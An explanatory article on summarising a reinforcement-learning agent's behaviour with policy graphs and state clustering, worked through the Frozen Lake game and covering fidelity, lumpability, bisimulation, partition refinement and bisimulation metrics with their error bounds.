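# Policy graphs and state clustering as summaries of an agent's whole behaviour

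## Policies, states and summaries

A policy graph is a diagram of how an artificial agent behaves over a whole task. Each node stands for a group of situations, and each arrow shows how often the agent moves from one group to another and by which action. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning draw these graphs for agents that learn by trial and error, usually using a neural network, because nobody can predict such an agent's behaviour by inspecting the network's weights. A more popular way to summarise an agent is to show a few well-chosen clips of it at work, but this leaves out most of its behaviour. A policy graph covers all of the behaviour, but only by treating many different situations as one.

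### A game on slippery ice

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a series of time steps. At each step it is in a *state*, the situation of its environment at that moment. It picks an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and moves to a new state. One complete sequence from start to end is a *run*, which many papers call an "episode" or "trajectory". The standard account is *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto (2018). It also requires the state to include everything about the past that affects the future.

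*Frozen Lake*, a practice game in the Gymnasium software library, is small enough to work through by hand. A player tries to cross a lake of 16 squares, from the top left corner to the bottom right, without falling into a hole. The squares are the states, and the actions are left, down, right and up. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. The ice is slippery. In gmgn's *Frozen lake environment*, a copy of the game, the player moves in the intended direction or one of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability 1/3. A move off the board leaves the player in place.

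A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Here is a good one for the standard map:

| 0 (start): left | 1: up | 2: up | 3: up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: left | 5: hole | 6: left | 7: hole |
| 8: up | 9: down | 10: left | 11: hole |
| 12: hole | 13: right | 14: down | 15: goal |

The *value* of a state is the reward the agent can expect to collect from there onward, with later rewards counting for less:

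$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots \mid \text{start in } s\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R_1, R_2, \dots$ are the future rewards, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a lucky run that reaches the goal in six moves, the fewest possible, earns $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. With $\gamma = 1$, later rewards count in full, so the value of a square on the lake is the chance of reaching the goal from it. For the policy in the table, that chance is 14/17 from the start, or 82%, if the game sets no limit on steps. The *action value* $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity for an agent that takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards.

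Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain. Each square leads to its successors with set probabilities, which depend on the current square alone:

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

This is a *Markov chain*. For example, the agent goes up from square 8, and the next square is 4, 8 or 9 with probability 1/3 each. Probabilities like these determine the agent's whole behaviour on the lake. A run lasts 49 steps on average, and the agent spends 30% of them in the start square, where it stays until it slips downward.

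### Why a list of actions does not help

Written out square by square, the policy is left, up, up, up, left, left, up, down, left, right, down. The list is complete, but a person learns almost nothing from it. A slip never carries the player backwards, so the safe course is to steer directly away from the most dangerous neighbouring square, and this explains every entry. To someone who hasn't noticed it, the action in square 14 looks like a mistake, because the agent is right beside the goal and pushes down against the edge of the board.

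A patient reader can find the idea behind a policy that covers eleven squares, but real tasks have too many states for this. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose states combine speed, weather, road conditions, distances, and camera and radar readings. Even an experienced driver will never have encountered or imagined many of these states. Listing the car's action in each one is infeasible, so a summary has to either select some states or group states together.

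### Choosing examples or merging states

Selection gives an *example set*. The best-known method comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. Their algorithm watches the agent in simulation and scores each state by its importance, the gap between the best and the worst action value:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q_\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q_\pi(s,a)$$

The method keeps the highest-scoring moments, along with some steps before and after each. In the experiments, a summary consisted of five 40-state clips of an agent playing Pac-Man. Participants picked the better of two agents more reliably from these clips than from random ones, and far more reliably than from the opening moments of play.

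On the frozen lake (with $\gamma = 1$), the same formula gives squares 10 and 13 the top score, 0.31, and the start square a score of zero, since no action there can do harm. Clips would therefore centre on the two risky squares, and a viewer could not tell that the agent spends a third of its time at the start. Amir and Amir wrote that a summary should convey how likely each state is, so that people do not give single events too much or too little weight. In one of their comparisons, participants judged better with the chosen clips than with random ones but felt no more confident, and the researchers suspected that viewers do not know what a short summary has left out.

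Merging works on the whole record. It puts states into groups, called *abstract states*, and counts how the agent moves between the groups. Suppose someone divides the lake into the left edge (squares 0, 4 and 8), the top edge (1, 2 and 3), the lower middle (9, 10, 13 and 14) and the gap between two holes (6). The policy above then produces this graph, here as a table:

| From | Next step |
|---|---|
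| Left edge | stays 92%, lower middle 8% |
| Lower middle | stays 76%, left edge 12%, goal 7%, gap 5% |
| Gap | top edge 33%, lower middle 33%, hole 33% |
| Top edge | stays 93%, left edge 7% |

Four kinds of fact are visible here that no handful of clips can establish. The first is frequency: the agent spends 70% of its steps on the left edge. There is a loop, because the agent keeps sliding back from the lower middle to the left edge, 1.4 times in an average run. There are alternative routes, one straight on to the goal and one round by the gap and the top edge. And there is an absence: no arrow runs from either edge or from the lower middle to a hole, so the gap is the only place where the agent can fall in. (These figures come from the exact chain. A graph that someone builds from recorded runs can show only that a thing did not happen in those runs.)

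Merging squares also hides differences between them. The agent takes three different actions in the lower middle, and the 7% chance of stepping from there to the goal is an average of 1/3 in square 14 and zero in the other three squares. An example from square 14 would show the agent moving toward the edge of the board until it slips into the goal. The merged graph is also wrong about timing when read as a Markov chain. It gives a player in the start square an 8% chance of being in the lower middle one step later, but the trip takes at least three moves. Where the agent goes next depends on which left-edge square it is in, and the merged graph doesn't record that. Some mergers avoid these problems. The exact condition is bisimulation, which *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as merged states giving the same immediate rewards and the same transitions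 to other groups whatever the action.

Two surveys with the main title *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* classify these methods differently. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) sort 49 papers by what they explain: single actions, the influence of training and the task, or long-term behaviour. They place both example sets and merged states under long-term behaviour, which they call less studied. They find that example sets bring out extreme moments, which is useful where the stakes are high, but do not help a person understand how the behaviours fit together. They also note that abstraction excludes information by definition. Saulières (2026) covers more than 250 papers and counts example sets as policy summaries, with 13 works that select sequences and 8 that select critical states. The survey puts the nine works on graphs in a separate category, surrogate models, which are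 readable substitutes for an opaque policy. This category makes it clear that a policy graph is a model of the agent and can be wrong in a way that an unedited clip cannot.

### Clusters and embeddings

The lake is easy to divide by eye, but for larger tasks researchers usually leave the grouping to an algorithm, most often *k-means clustering*. The user represents each state as a point (a list of numbers) and chooses how many groups, $k$, to form. The algorithm places $k$ centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. This tends to keep squared distances within groups small, but the result depends on where the centres began and may not be the best division. Minimising these distances also can't determine $k$, because the smallest achievable total falls as $k$ grows and reaches zero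 when every state has its own group, which summarises nothing. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) applies this method, which dates from the 1950s, to states coded as predicates, yes-or-no statements such as "the car is moving right". It then describes each group by the statements on which its most common members agree.

The clusters depend on how distance between states is measured. Squares 8 and 9 are neighbours on the map, so k-means run on map positions may merge them, although the agent goes up in one and down in the other. An *embedding* maps states to points so that distance reflects some chosen kind of similarity. If the four action values are the coordinates, square 8 is far from square 9 and at exactly the same point as squares 1 and 3, on the other side of the lake. In all three squares, the agent has a hole directly below it, and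 going up is worth 0.82 while any other action is worth 0.55. With neural networks, researchers commonly take the embedding from the network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes a state. Milani and colleagues describe the hope that the agent treats nearby states in this space similarly. The earliest work on Atari-playing networks clustered states in such a space. One model it produced, the semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP), also groups sequences of actions. Other policy graphs group states by their features, without using the network.

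### Fidelity and its blind spot

The usual test of such a summary is *fidelity*, the share of time steps on which it predicts the action the agent takes. For a run of $T$ steps,

$$F = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{a}(s_t) = a_t\right]$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action, $\hat{a}(s_t)$ is the prediction, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. Let the graph of the lake predict, for each group, the action that the agent takes most often there: left on the left edge, down in the lower middle. One possible run of ten steps then scores as follows.

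| Step | Square | Agent | Prediction | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | left | left | yes |
| 2 | 0 | left | left | yes |
| 3 | 4 | left | left | yes |
| 4 | 8 | up | left | no |
| 5 | 9 | down | down | yes |
| 6 | 10 | left | down | no |
| 7 | 14 | down | down | yes |
| 8 | 13 | right | down | no |
| 9 | 14 | down | down | yes |
| 10 | 14 | down | down | yes |

Seven of the ten steps match, so the fidelity is 0.7. Splitting the lower middle back into its four squares corrects two of the misses, leaving only square 8 wrong, and raises the fidelity to 0.9 on this run and 0.84 over many runs. But a player who followed the predictions would never reach the goal. They would go left in squares 0, 4 and 8, sliding up and down the left edge until they slipped into the hole at square 12, which the real agent never enters.

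Fidelity misses this because it scores one action at a time, on states the agent has visited, and gives every step the same weight. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, explains that small disagreements compound because a different action leads to a different next state, so the model and the agent end up in different parts of the state space. His example is a set of decision trees that imitated car-driving policies. The largest trees matched the original policy's action on more than 99.9% of unseen test samples, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Bewley also asks which states the score should cover. The obvious choice is the states the agent visits, but one could also use the states the model would visit or a selection of interesting ones, and the scores generally differ. On the lake, scoring the doomed player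 on the states it visits would not help, since it agrees with the agent on 83% of those steps.

Bewley concludes that we should not judge an explanatory model by letting it act. That seems right for a model that only labels single decisions. But a policy graph is also meant to be read by following its arrows from node to node, and fidelity does not check the arrows. If we merge squares 1, 3 and 8, in which the agent always goes up, and leave every other square alone, fidelity is 100%. Yet the graph gives an agent in the top right corner a 28% chance of being in square 9 one step later. Square 9 is two rows down and two columns across, too far for a single move. Many published graphs lack even a check of their labels. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), clustering-based summaries typically have no formal way to evaluate how closely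 they reflect the agent's decisions or how well they apply to situations outside the recorded runs.

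## When merging states loses nothing (1960 to 2006)

In the graph of the frozen lake, the agent had an 8% chance of stepping from the left edge to the lower middle. That figure is an average of a 1/3 chance from square 8 and zero chance from squares 0 and 4. Merging states loses nothing when every state in a group has the same chance of leading to each of the other groups. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell, two mathematicians at Dartmouth College, stated this condition for Markov chains in 1960. Later definitions for agents that choose actions build on the same idea.

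### Lumping a Markov chain

Kemeny and Snell (1976), in *Finite Markov Chains*, a textbook first published in 1960, ask when we can combine the states of a chain and still treat the result as a Markov chain. Their example is the weather in the Land of Oz, where tomorrow's weather depends only on today's:

| Today | Rain tomorrow | Nice tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
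| Nice | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Suppose we only want to know whether the weather is good or bad, and we count both rain and snow as bad. Rain and snow have the same chance, 1/4, of being followed by a nice day, so the kind of bad day doesn't affect the chance of good weather the next day. In the combined two-state chain, a bad day always follows a good one, and a good day follows a bad one with probability 1/4. Combining nice days with snowy days doesn't work, because rain follows a nice day half the time and a snowy day only a quarter of the time.

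Kemeny and Snell call a chain *lumpable* with respect to a grouping if the grouped process is a Markov chain, with the same transition probabilities, wherever the original chain starts. They prove that this holds exactly when, for every two groups $A$ and $B$ and every two states $s$ and $t$ in $A$,

$$\sum_{s' \in B} P(s' \mid s) = \sum_{s' \in B} P(s' \mid t)$$

The proof is short. If two states in a group had different probabilities of moving to some group, the chance of reaching that group would depend on which of the two the chain started in. When all the states in a group have the same probabilities, every mixture of them does too, so knowing more about the exact state from the chain's past can't change the prediction.

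In matrix form, the lumped chain is $\hat{P} = UPV$. Multiplying the original table $P$ by $V$ adds up the columns in each group, and multiplying by $U$ averages the rows in each group. Kemeny and Snell weight the members of a group equally but note that any other weights would do, since the rows being averaged are identical. They also find that $\hat{P}^n = UP^nV$, so the small chain gives the correct group probabilities any number of steps ahead. A person can therefore follow the arrows of a lumpable graph through several nodes without error, which was not true in the lake example.

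### Adding actions and rewards

In a decision process, the next state also depends on the action, so a grouping has to work for several actions at once. Computer scientists already had a suitable idea in *bisimulation*, a way of deciding when two states of a computing process behave alike, which Milner and Park developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*, extended it to systems that move with set probabilities. In their version, two states are equivalent if each action possible in one is possible in the other and leads to equivalent states with the same probabilities.

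Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, brought the idea to planning and pointed out its close relation to lumpability. Later papers usually cite a longer treatment by Givan, Dean and Greig (2003). Two states $s$ and $t$ may share a group if, for every action $a$ and every group $C$,

$$R(s,a) = R(t,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in C} p(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{s' \in C} p(s' \mid t,a)$$

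where $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Dean and Givan show that an optimal policy for the merged task is also optimal in the original one. One of their examples has three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C, and so eight states. The reward depends on A alone. The chance that A will be true at the next step depends on A and, when A is false, also on B. Three groups are enough: A true, A false with B true, and both false. Variable C drops out, because neither the reward nor the future of A depends on it.

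Whether two states can merge without loss depends on which other states merge. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) describes an agent in a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. If the hallway is $N$ squares wide and $M$ squares long, there are $N \times M$ states, but only the distance to the exit matters. Treating each row across the hallway as one state leaves $M$ states and loses nothing. But if we merge only one row, the condition fails, because the square that the agent reaches by stepping forward into the next row depends on its column, and the merged state doesn't include the column.

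### One policy or every action

Bisimulation in this form covers every action in every state, including actions that the agent never takes. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) calls this pessimistic, because two states count as different even if they differ only under a terrible action. Castro defined *on-policy bisimulation* in that paper, which depends only on the rewards and transitions that a given policy $\pi$ produces. Since a fixed policy turns a decision process into a Markov chain, on-policy bisimulation is lumpability with the added condition that merged states have the same reward. Dean and Givan had earlier done something similar to evaluate a policy, altering the task so that any action the policy does not prescribe leaves the state unchanged.

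Ordinary bisimulation and the version for a single policy do not imply each other, as *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains. In Abel's hallway, all the squares in a row are equivalent under every action. If a badly trained agent walks forward on the left side and stands still on the right, its behaviour differs between squares that ordinary bisimulation merges, and the summary would hide a fault that someone might be looking for. Squares can also be equivalent under the agent's policy but not under all actions. Suppose a square room has the goal in its top right corner, and the agent goes up from the square below the goal and right from the square to the left of the goal. The agent reaches the goal in one step from both squares, but going up from the one to the left of the goal would bump it into the wall.

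A summary of behaviour needs the version for one policy. It describes what happens when this agent acts, and the consequences of actions it would never choose are no part of that. (They do matter to someone who wants to know what would happen if another controller took over, and such a graph cannot answer that question.) But rewards are the wrong thing to compare. The two squares beside the goal agree on reward, while the agent goes up in one and right in the other. To describe what the agent does, we should compare actions instead. For an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, the condition is

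$$\pi(s) = \pi(t) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in C} P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_{s' \in C} P_\pi(s' \mid t) \quad\text{for every group } C$$

(If the policy itself is random, merged states must agree on the probability of each combination of action and next group.) When this condition holds, merged states produce the same sequences of actions with the same probabilities, over any number of steps.

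The condition is slightly stricter than that result requires. Suppose the agent goes up in states $x$ and $x'$. From $x$ it moves to $y_1$ or $y_2$ with equal probability and goes right in either state, then always stops if it came through $y_1$ and turns left if it came through $y_2$. From $x'$ it moves to $y'$, goes right, and then stops or turns left with equal probability. A person who sees only the actions can never tell $x$ from $x'$, but bisimulation separates them because the final action is settled a step earlier from $x$. In *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009) compared bisimulation with this looser standard, under which states are equivalent if they produce the same distribution of observation sequences. They found that the relation between the two depends on how much of the state an observer can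 see.

### Splitting groups until they agree

Dean and Givan's algorithm finds the largest groups that satisfy the condition, using a procedure called *partition refinement*. It starts with groups that are too large and looks for one whose states have different chances of reaching some group. It splits that group into parts whose states have equal chances of reaching it, then repeats the search until no such differences remain. Two states that differ in this way at any stage cannot share a group in the final answer, so every split is correct and the order of the splits does not affect the result. The number of splits grows in proportion to the final number of groups, and the number of checks grows with the square of that number.

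Here is an example with eight states and no randomness at all. Under a fixed policy, $a_1$ leads to $b_1$, $a_2$ to $b_2$ and $a_3$ to $b_3$. Then $b_1$ and $b_3$ lead to $g$, while $b_2$ leads to $h$. States $g$ and $h$ repeat for ever. The agent takes the action "right" in all the $a$ and $b$ states, "stop" in $g$ and "left" in $h$. We start by grouping states with the same action:

| Round | Groups | Disagreement |
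|---|---|---|
| Start | {a1, a2, a3, b1, b2, b3}, {g}, {h} | b1 and b3 lead to g, b2 leads to h, and the a states stay in the large group |
| 1 | {a1, a2, a3}, {b1, b3}, {b2}, {g}, {h} | a1 and a3 lead to {b1, b3}, but a2 leads to {b2} |
| 2 | {a1, a3}, {a2}, {b1, b3}, {b2}, {g}, {h} | none |

Eight states have become six groups. The algorithm took two rounds to separate $a_1$ from $a_2$ because the agent goes right twice from either state, then stops if it started in $a_1$ or goes left if it started in $a_2$. Each round compares behaviour one step further ahead, so two states stay together only if no difference ever appears.

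### Randomness that the agent does not have

Six groups are only two fewer than the original eight states, so we could merge further by putting all the $a$ states into one group and all the $b$ states into another. The $a$ group then always leads to the $b$ group, which leads to $g$ with probability 2/3 and to $h$ with probability 1/3. This graph's fidelity is 100%, since the agent goes right in every $a$ and $b$ state. But a reader will conclude from it that the outcome is a matter of chance, when the starting state determines it.

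The 2/3 is not even a property of the agent. It comes from how often each state turned up in the recorded runs. For a merged group $B$, the weight on the arrow to another group $C$ is

$$\hat{P}(C \mid B) = \sum_{s \in B} w(s) \sum_{s' \in C} P_\pi(s' \mid s)$$

where $w(s)$ is the share of visits to the group that were visits to state $s$. We get 2/3 and 1/3 if the runs start equally often in $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. If 90% of them start in $a_2$, the same agent yields a graph in which $h$ follows with probability 90%. If none of them do, $h$ disappears from the graph. Collecting more runs makes the figure more precise but does not remove the false randomness. Abel's definition of a merged decision process includes such a weighting for this reason: without it, the transition probabilities between groups are undefined. Only when the grouping is lumpable do the weights cease to matter.

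Merging only the $a$ states doesn't fix this. The $a$ group then leads to {b1, b3} with probability 2/3 and to {b2} with probability 1/3, so the apparent randomness has only moved one step earlier. If the agent and the environment are both deterministic, any arrow with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 proves that a merger has lost something that matters. This test doesn't work on the slippery lake, because the percentages there combine real randomness from the ice with false randomness from merging.

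The merged graph makes a fixed difference between situations look like chance. A set of clips avoids this because each clip shows what follows from one state, and clips from $a_1$ and $a_2$ side by side would show the runs diverging at the third step. But a viewer who saw only clips from $a_1$ and $a_3$ would never learn that $h$ exists. The merged graph includes $h$ and, if the runs are representative, gives the right overall frequency.

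### Five degrees of merging

By the 2000s, researchers had proposed many rules for merging states, mostly to speed up planning and learning. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, ordered five kinds from finest to coarsest. In the table, $Q^*$ is the action value under an optimal policy, one that gets the highest possible value in every state. Planning means computing a policy from the merged rewards and transitions, while Q-learning estimates action values from experience.

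| Kind | Merged states agree on | Planning on the groups | Q-learning on the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | reward and chance of reaching each group, for every action | finds an optimal policy | finds an optimal policy |
| $Q^\pi$ | the value of every action under every policy | finds an optimal policy | finds an optimal policy |
| $Q^*$ | the value of every action under an optimal policy | finds an optimal policy | finds an optimal policy |
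| $a^*$ | the best action and its value | finds an optimal policy | may never settle, but its preferred actions are optimal |
| $\pi^*$ | the best action | may find a worse policy | may find a worse policy |

The model kind is bisimulation over all actions. Any grouping that satisfies one row also satisfies the rows below it, so lower rows allow more merging but preserve less. In the last row, all the states in a group share a best action, so the groups can still express an optimal policy. Planning and Q-learning may not find that policy, because they choose actions by comparing values, and merged states may have very different values. Averaging those values can make the wrong action look best.

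Walsh, Li and Littman (2006), in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, give an example of how much the choice of abstraction matters. The agent moves on a small grid with coordinates X and Y. It can also raise a counter or change a colour, each of which has $d$ possible values, so the number of states grows with $d^2$. The counter affects nothing, so a $Q^*$ abstraction drops it. The colour affects only the penalty for changing it, and a good policy has no reason to change it. An $a^*$ abstraction therefore drops the colour as well, and the number of states no longer depends on $d$. A $\pi^*$ abstraction keeps only X, which gives the smallest model of the three, but planning with it produces a worse policy.

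Li and colleagues' order measures what a planner or learner needs, which differs from what a person needs to understand an agent. When $\gamma = 1$, the policy in the table for the lake is optimal, and squares 1, 3 and 8 have identical action values. Merging them is a legitimate $Q^*$ abstraction and does a planner no harm, but the graph from this merger allowed the impossible jump from the top right corner to square 9. Of the five kinds of abstraction, only the model kind guarantees anything about where the agent goes next. Fidelity corresponds to the bottom row with the agent's own policy in place of the optimal one, so a perfect score means only that merged states share an action.

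The same limit applies when states are grouped by a neural network's internal activations. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) suggests treating a network's internal features as a state abstraction and its remaining layers as a function that estimates values from them. If two states produce identical activations in a late layer, the network must assign the same values to their actions. But the two states may still not lead to similar states, unless training happened to make the features carry that information.

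### Why exact mergers are rare

On the frozen lake, partition refinement merges no two of the eleven squares where the agent acts. Only square 14 can lead to the goal in one move, and only square 6 can lead to a hole. Refinement therefore separates these two first, then the squares that lead to them, and so on until every square is alone. Ordinary bisimulation over all four actions doesn't merge any of these squares either. The only states that merge are ones where the game is already over. In a task like this, almost every state differs from its neighbours in some way that eventually matters, so an exact method has to keep almost all of them separate.

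Santos and colleagues (2015) report that bisimulation can produce equivalent problems half the size of the original. This helps a computer solve the problem, but a problem with a million states would still have 500,000, too many for a person to read. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, note that exact methods find nothing to merge in environments where no two situations are exactly alike. A self-driving car that records its speed and distances to several decimal places operates in such an environment.

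Describing the groups can also be hard. Many planning problems define states by yes-or-no variables instead of listing them, so we want to describe each group with a logical formula, such as "A is false and B is true". Dean and Givan prove that finding the largest exact groups in this form is NP-hard, even when the final formulas are short, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. The hard part is keeping the formulas simple, which they must be for a person to read them.

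Exact bisimulation is fragile as well. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) warns that slight changes in the rewards or probabilities can produce vastly different groups, and the version for a single policy has the same weakness. In the eight-state example, suppose $b_3$ leads to $h$ instead of $g$ one time in a thousand. Then $b_1$ and $b_3$ can no longer share a group, so neither can $a_1$ and $a_3$, and each of the eight states ends up in its own group. Estimating the probabilities from recorded runs causes the same problem even when two states really are equivalent. If both have a 1/3 chance of reaching some group, a hundred visits to each might give 31 and 36 arrivals, and an exact test would split them. A usable method has to tolerate small differences, so it needs a distance between states instead of a yes-or-no test of equivalence.

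## Measuring how much a merger loses (2004 to 2026)

An exact test for bisimilarity separates two almost identical states just as it separates two that have nothing in common. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) replaced the test with a distance that is zero when two states are bisimilar and grows smoothly as their rewards and transition probabilities differ more.

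### Rewards now and states later

The distance between two states has two parts, the difference in immediate reward and the difference in where the states lead:

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Big( c_R\,|R(s,a) - R(t,a)| + c_T\, W_d\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a),\, p(\cdot \mid t,a)\big) \Big)$$

The weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ add up to at most 1. Ferns and colleagues suggest setting $c_T$ to the discount factor $\gamma$ and $c_R$ to $1-\gamma$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so do the distances.

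$W_d$ is the *Wasserstein distance* between two probability distributions. If each distribution is a pile of sand spread over the states, $W_d$ is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where the work of moving a load is its weight times the distance it travels. For example, if one state leads to $g$ with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5, and both otherwise lead to $h$, then 0.1 of the sand must move from $g$ to $h$, which takes $0.1 \times d(g,h)$ of work. Ferns, Castro and colleagues (2006), in *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes*, list seven names for this quantity, including "Earth Mover's Distance".

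Take the eight-state example again, in which $a_1$ leads to $b_1$ and then to $g$ for ever, while $a_2$ leads to $b_2$ and then to $h$ for ever. Let each step in $g$ pay a reward of 1 and every other step pay nothing, with $\gamma = c_T = 0.9$ and $c_R = 0.1$. The policy is fixed, so there is no maximum over actions to take. States $g$ and $h$ differ in reward and each leads back to itself, which gives

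$$d(g,h) = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\, d(g,h), \quad\text{so}\quad d(g,h) = 1$$

The $b$ states have the same reward, so $d(b_1,b_2) = 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. One step earlier, $d(a_1,a_2) = 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

The distance also changes only slightly under the small disturbance that broke the exact grouping. If $b_3$ leads to $h$ instead of $g$ one time in a thousand, $b_1$ and $b_3$ are 0.0009 apart and $a_1$ and $a_3$ are 0.00081 apart, so both pairs stay together under any sensible tolerance.

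### Why there is only one answer

The formula defines $d$ in terms of itself, so it might seem to have several solutions or none. To find the solution, we start by setting every distance to zero and apply the formula repeatedly:

| Round | g and h | b1 and b2 | a1 and a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.171 | 0.081 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

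As in partition refinement, each round takes in one more step of the future. Suppose two starting tables of distances differ by at most $\delta$ in any entry. The total amount of sand is 1, so their transport costs differ by at most $\delta$, and after one round the tables differ by at most $0.9\,\delta$. The gap keeps shrinking, so both converge to the same table. There can't be two solutions, because applying the formula would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged. This is an instance of the Banach fixed-point theorem, which *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) uses for a version of these distances tied to one policy.

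Here, 44 rounds bring every distance within 0.01 of its limit. But each round requires solving a transport problem for every pair of states and every action. A task with 1,000 states has about half a million pairs, so the 44 rounds require about 22 million transport problems for each action. The worst-case time given in the 2006 paper for a single problem is $|S|^3 \log |S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of states.

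### What the distance guarantees about value

Ferns and colleagues prove that, if $c_T$ is at least $\gamma$, states that are close together have similar optimal values:

$$c_R\,|V^*(s) - V^*(t)| \le d(s,t)$$

This is because a difference in value comes either from the immediate reward or from the values of the next states. The formula includes the reward difference directly. If nearby next states have similar values, moving probability a short distance can't change the expected value much, so the transport cost bounds the remaining difference.

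In the eight-state example, the bound is tight. State $g$ has value $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, $b_1$ has value 9 and $a_1$ has value 8.1, while $h$, $b_2$ and $a_2$ all have value 0. Multiplying the differences by 0.1 gives exactly 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

The distance between any two of $a_2$, $b_2$ and $h$ is zero, because none of them ever leads to a reward. But the agent goes right in $a_2$ and $b_2$ and left in $h$, so a summary built on this distance could put all three in one node and lose that difference. Exact bisimulation has the same problem because it also compares rewards, and replacing equality with a distance does not fix it.

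### Late differences are cheap

To build groups, we choose a tolerance and merge states whose distance is below it. A tolerance of 0.85 keeps $g$ apart from $h$ and $b_1$ apart from $b_2$, but lets us merge $a_1$ with $a_2$. The agent is certain to end in $g$ from one of these and in $h$ from the other, but in the merged graph the outcome looks random. Discounting makes the distance smaller when the split comes two steps later instead of one, although the split matters just as much to a reader.

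A tolerance of 0.85 is very loose on a scale from 0 to 1, but a longer delay has the same effect at a stricter tolerance. If the agent took 22 steps to reach $g$ or $h$ instead of two, the starting states would be only $0.9^{22}$, or about 0.098, apart, despite their opposite outcomes. States $b_1$ and $g$ are slightly farther apart, at 0.1, although they differ only in a single step's reward and have identical futures after it. Someone checking whether an agent ever ends up somewhere dangerous would want the starting states to be farther apart than $b_1$ and $g$. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 (and lowering $c_R$ to 0.01) increases the distance between the starting states to 0.80, but also loosens the error bounds.

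The groups can also depend on which state is picked first. Ferns and colleagues pick a state as a seed, group it with the states within the tolerance, and start another group whenever they meet a state that is too far from every seed. With a tolerance of 0.85 and $a_1$ as the first seed, all eight states land in one group, because none is more than 0.81 from $a_1$. If we start from $g$ instead, we get two groups, one for the states that lead to reward and one for the rest. Closeness, unlike equivalence, is not transitive, so the same distances can produce quite different graphs.

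### Error bounds for approximate merging

For groups made in this way with tolerance $\varepsilon$, Ferns and colleagues show that the optimal value of a group and that of any state in it differ by at most $2\varepsilon / (c_R(1-\gamma))$, which is $200\,\varepsilon$ with the weights used here. No state can have a value above 10, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.05. A finer bound uses the average distance between a state and the members of its group. If we merge only the three $a$ states, with equal weights, the group has a value of 5.4 and $a_2$ has a value of 0. The error for $a_2$ is therefore 5.4, while the finer bound allows an error of 54.

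Ferns and colleagues tried their method on a grid of 25 squares. The finer bound was much tighter than the simple one and had roughly the same shape as the true error, but it grew looser as the discount factor rose. They also tested another distance, in which moving probability between any two states that are not bisimilar counts the same, however alike the states are. It was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute, but with a high discount factor it jumped from merging no states to merging all of them, with hardly any useful setting in between.

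Abel and colleagues studied a different loss. Suppose we find the best policy for the merged task and then use it in the original. How much reward do we give up? If merged states have optimal action values within $\varepsilon$ of each other, the loss from any state is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Merging can shift an action value by up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. An action that looks best on the groups may therefore be worse than the true best by twice that amount, and the agent can make such a mistake at every step, which brings in another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Abel and colleagues prove similar results for states whose action values are in similar proportions, and for states with similar rewards and transitions. This last kind is an approximate form of bisimulation, in which rewards and the chances of reaching each group may differ by up to $\varepsilon$. With $N$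 groups, its bound is

$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,(1 + \gamma(N-1))}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

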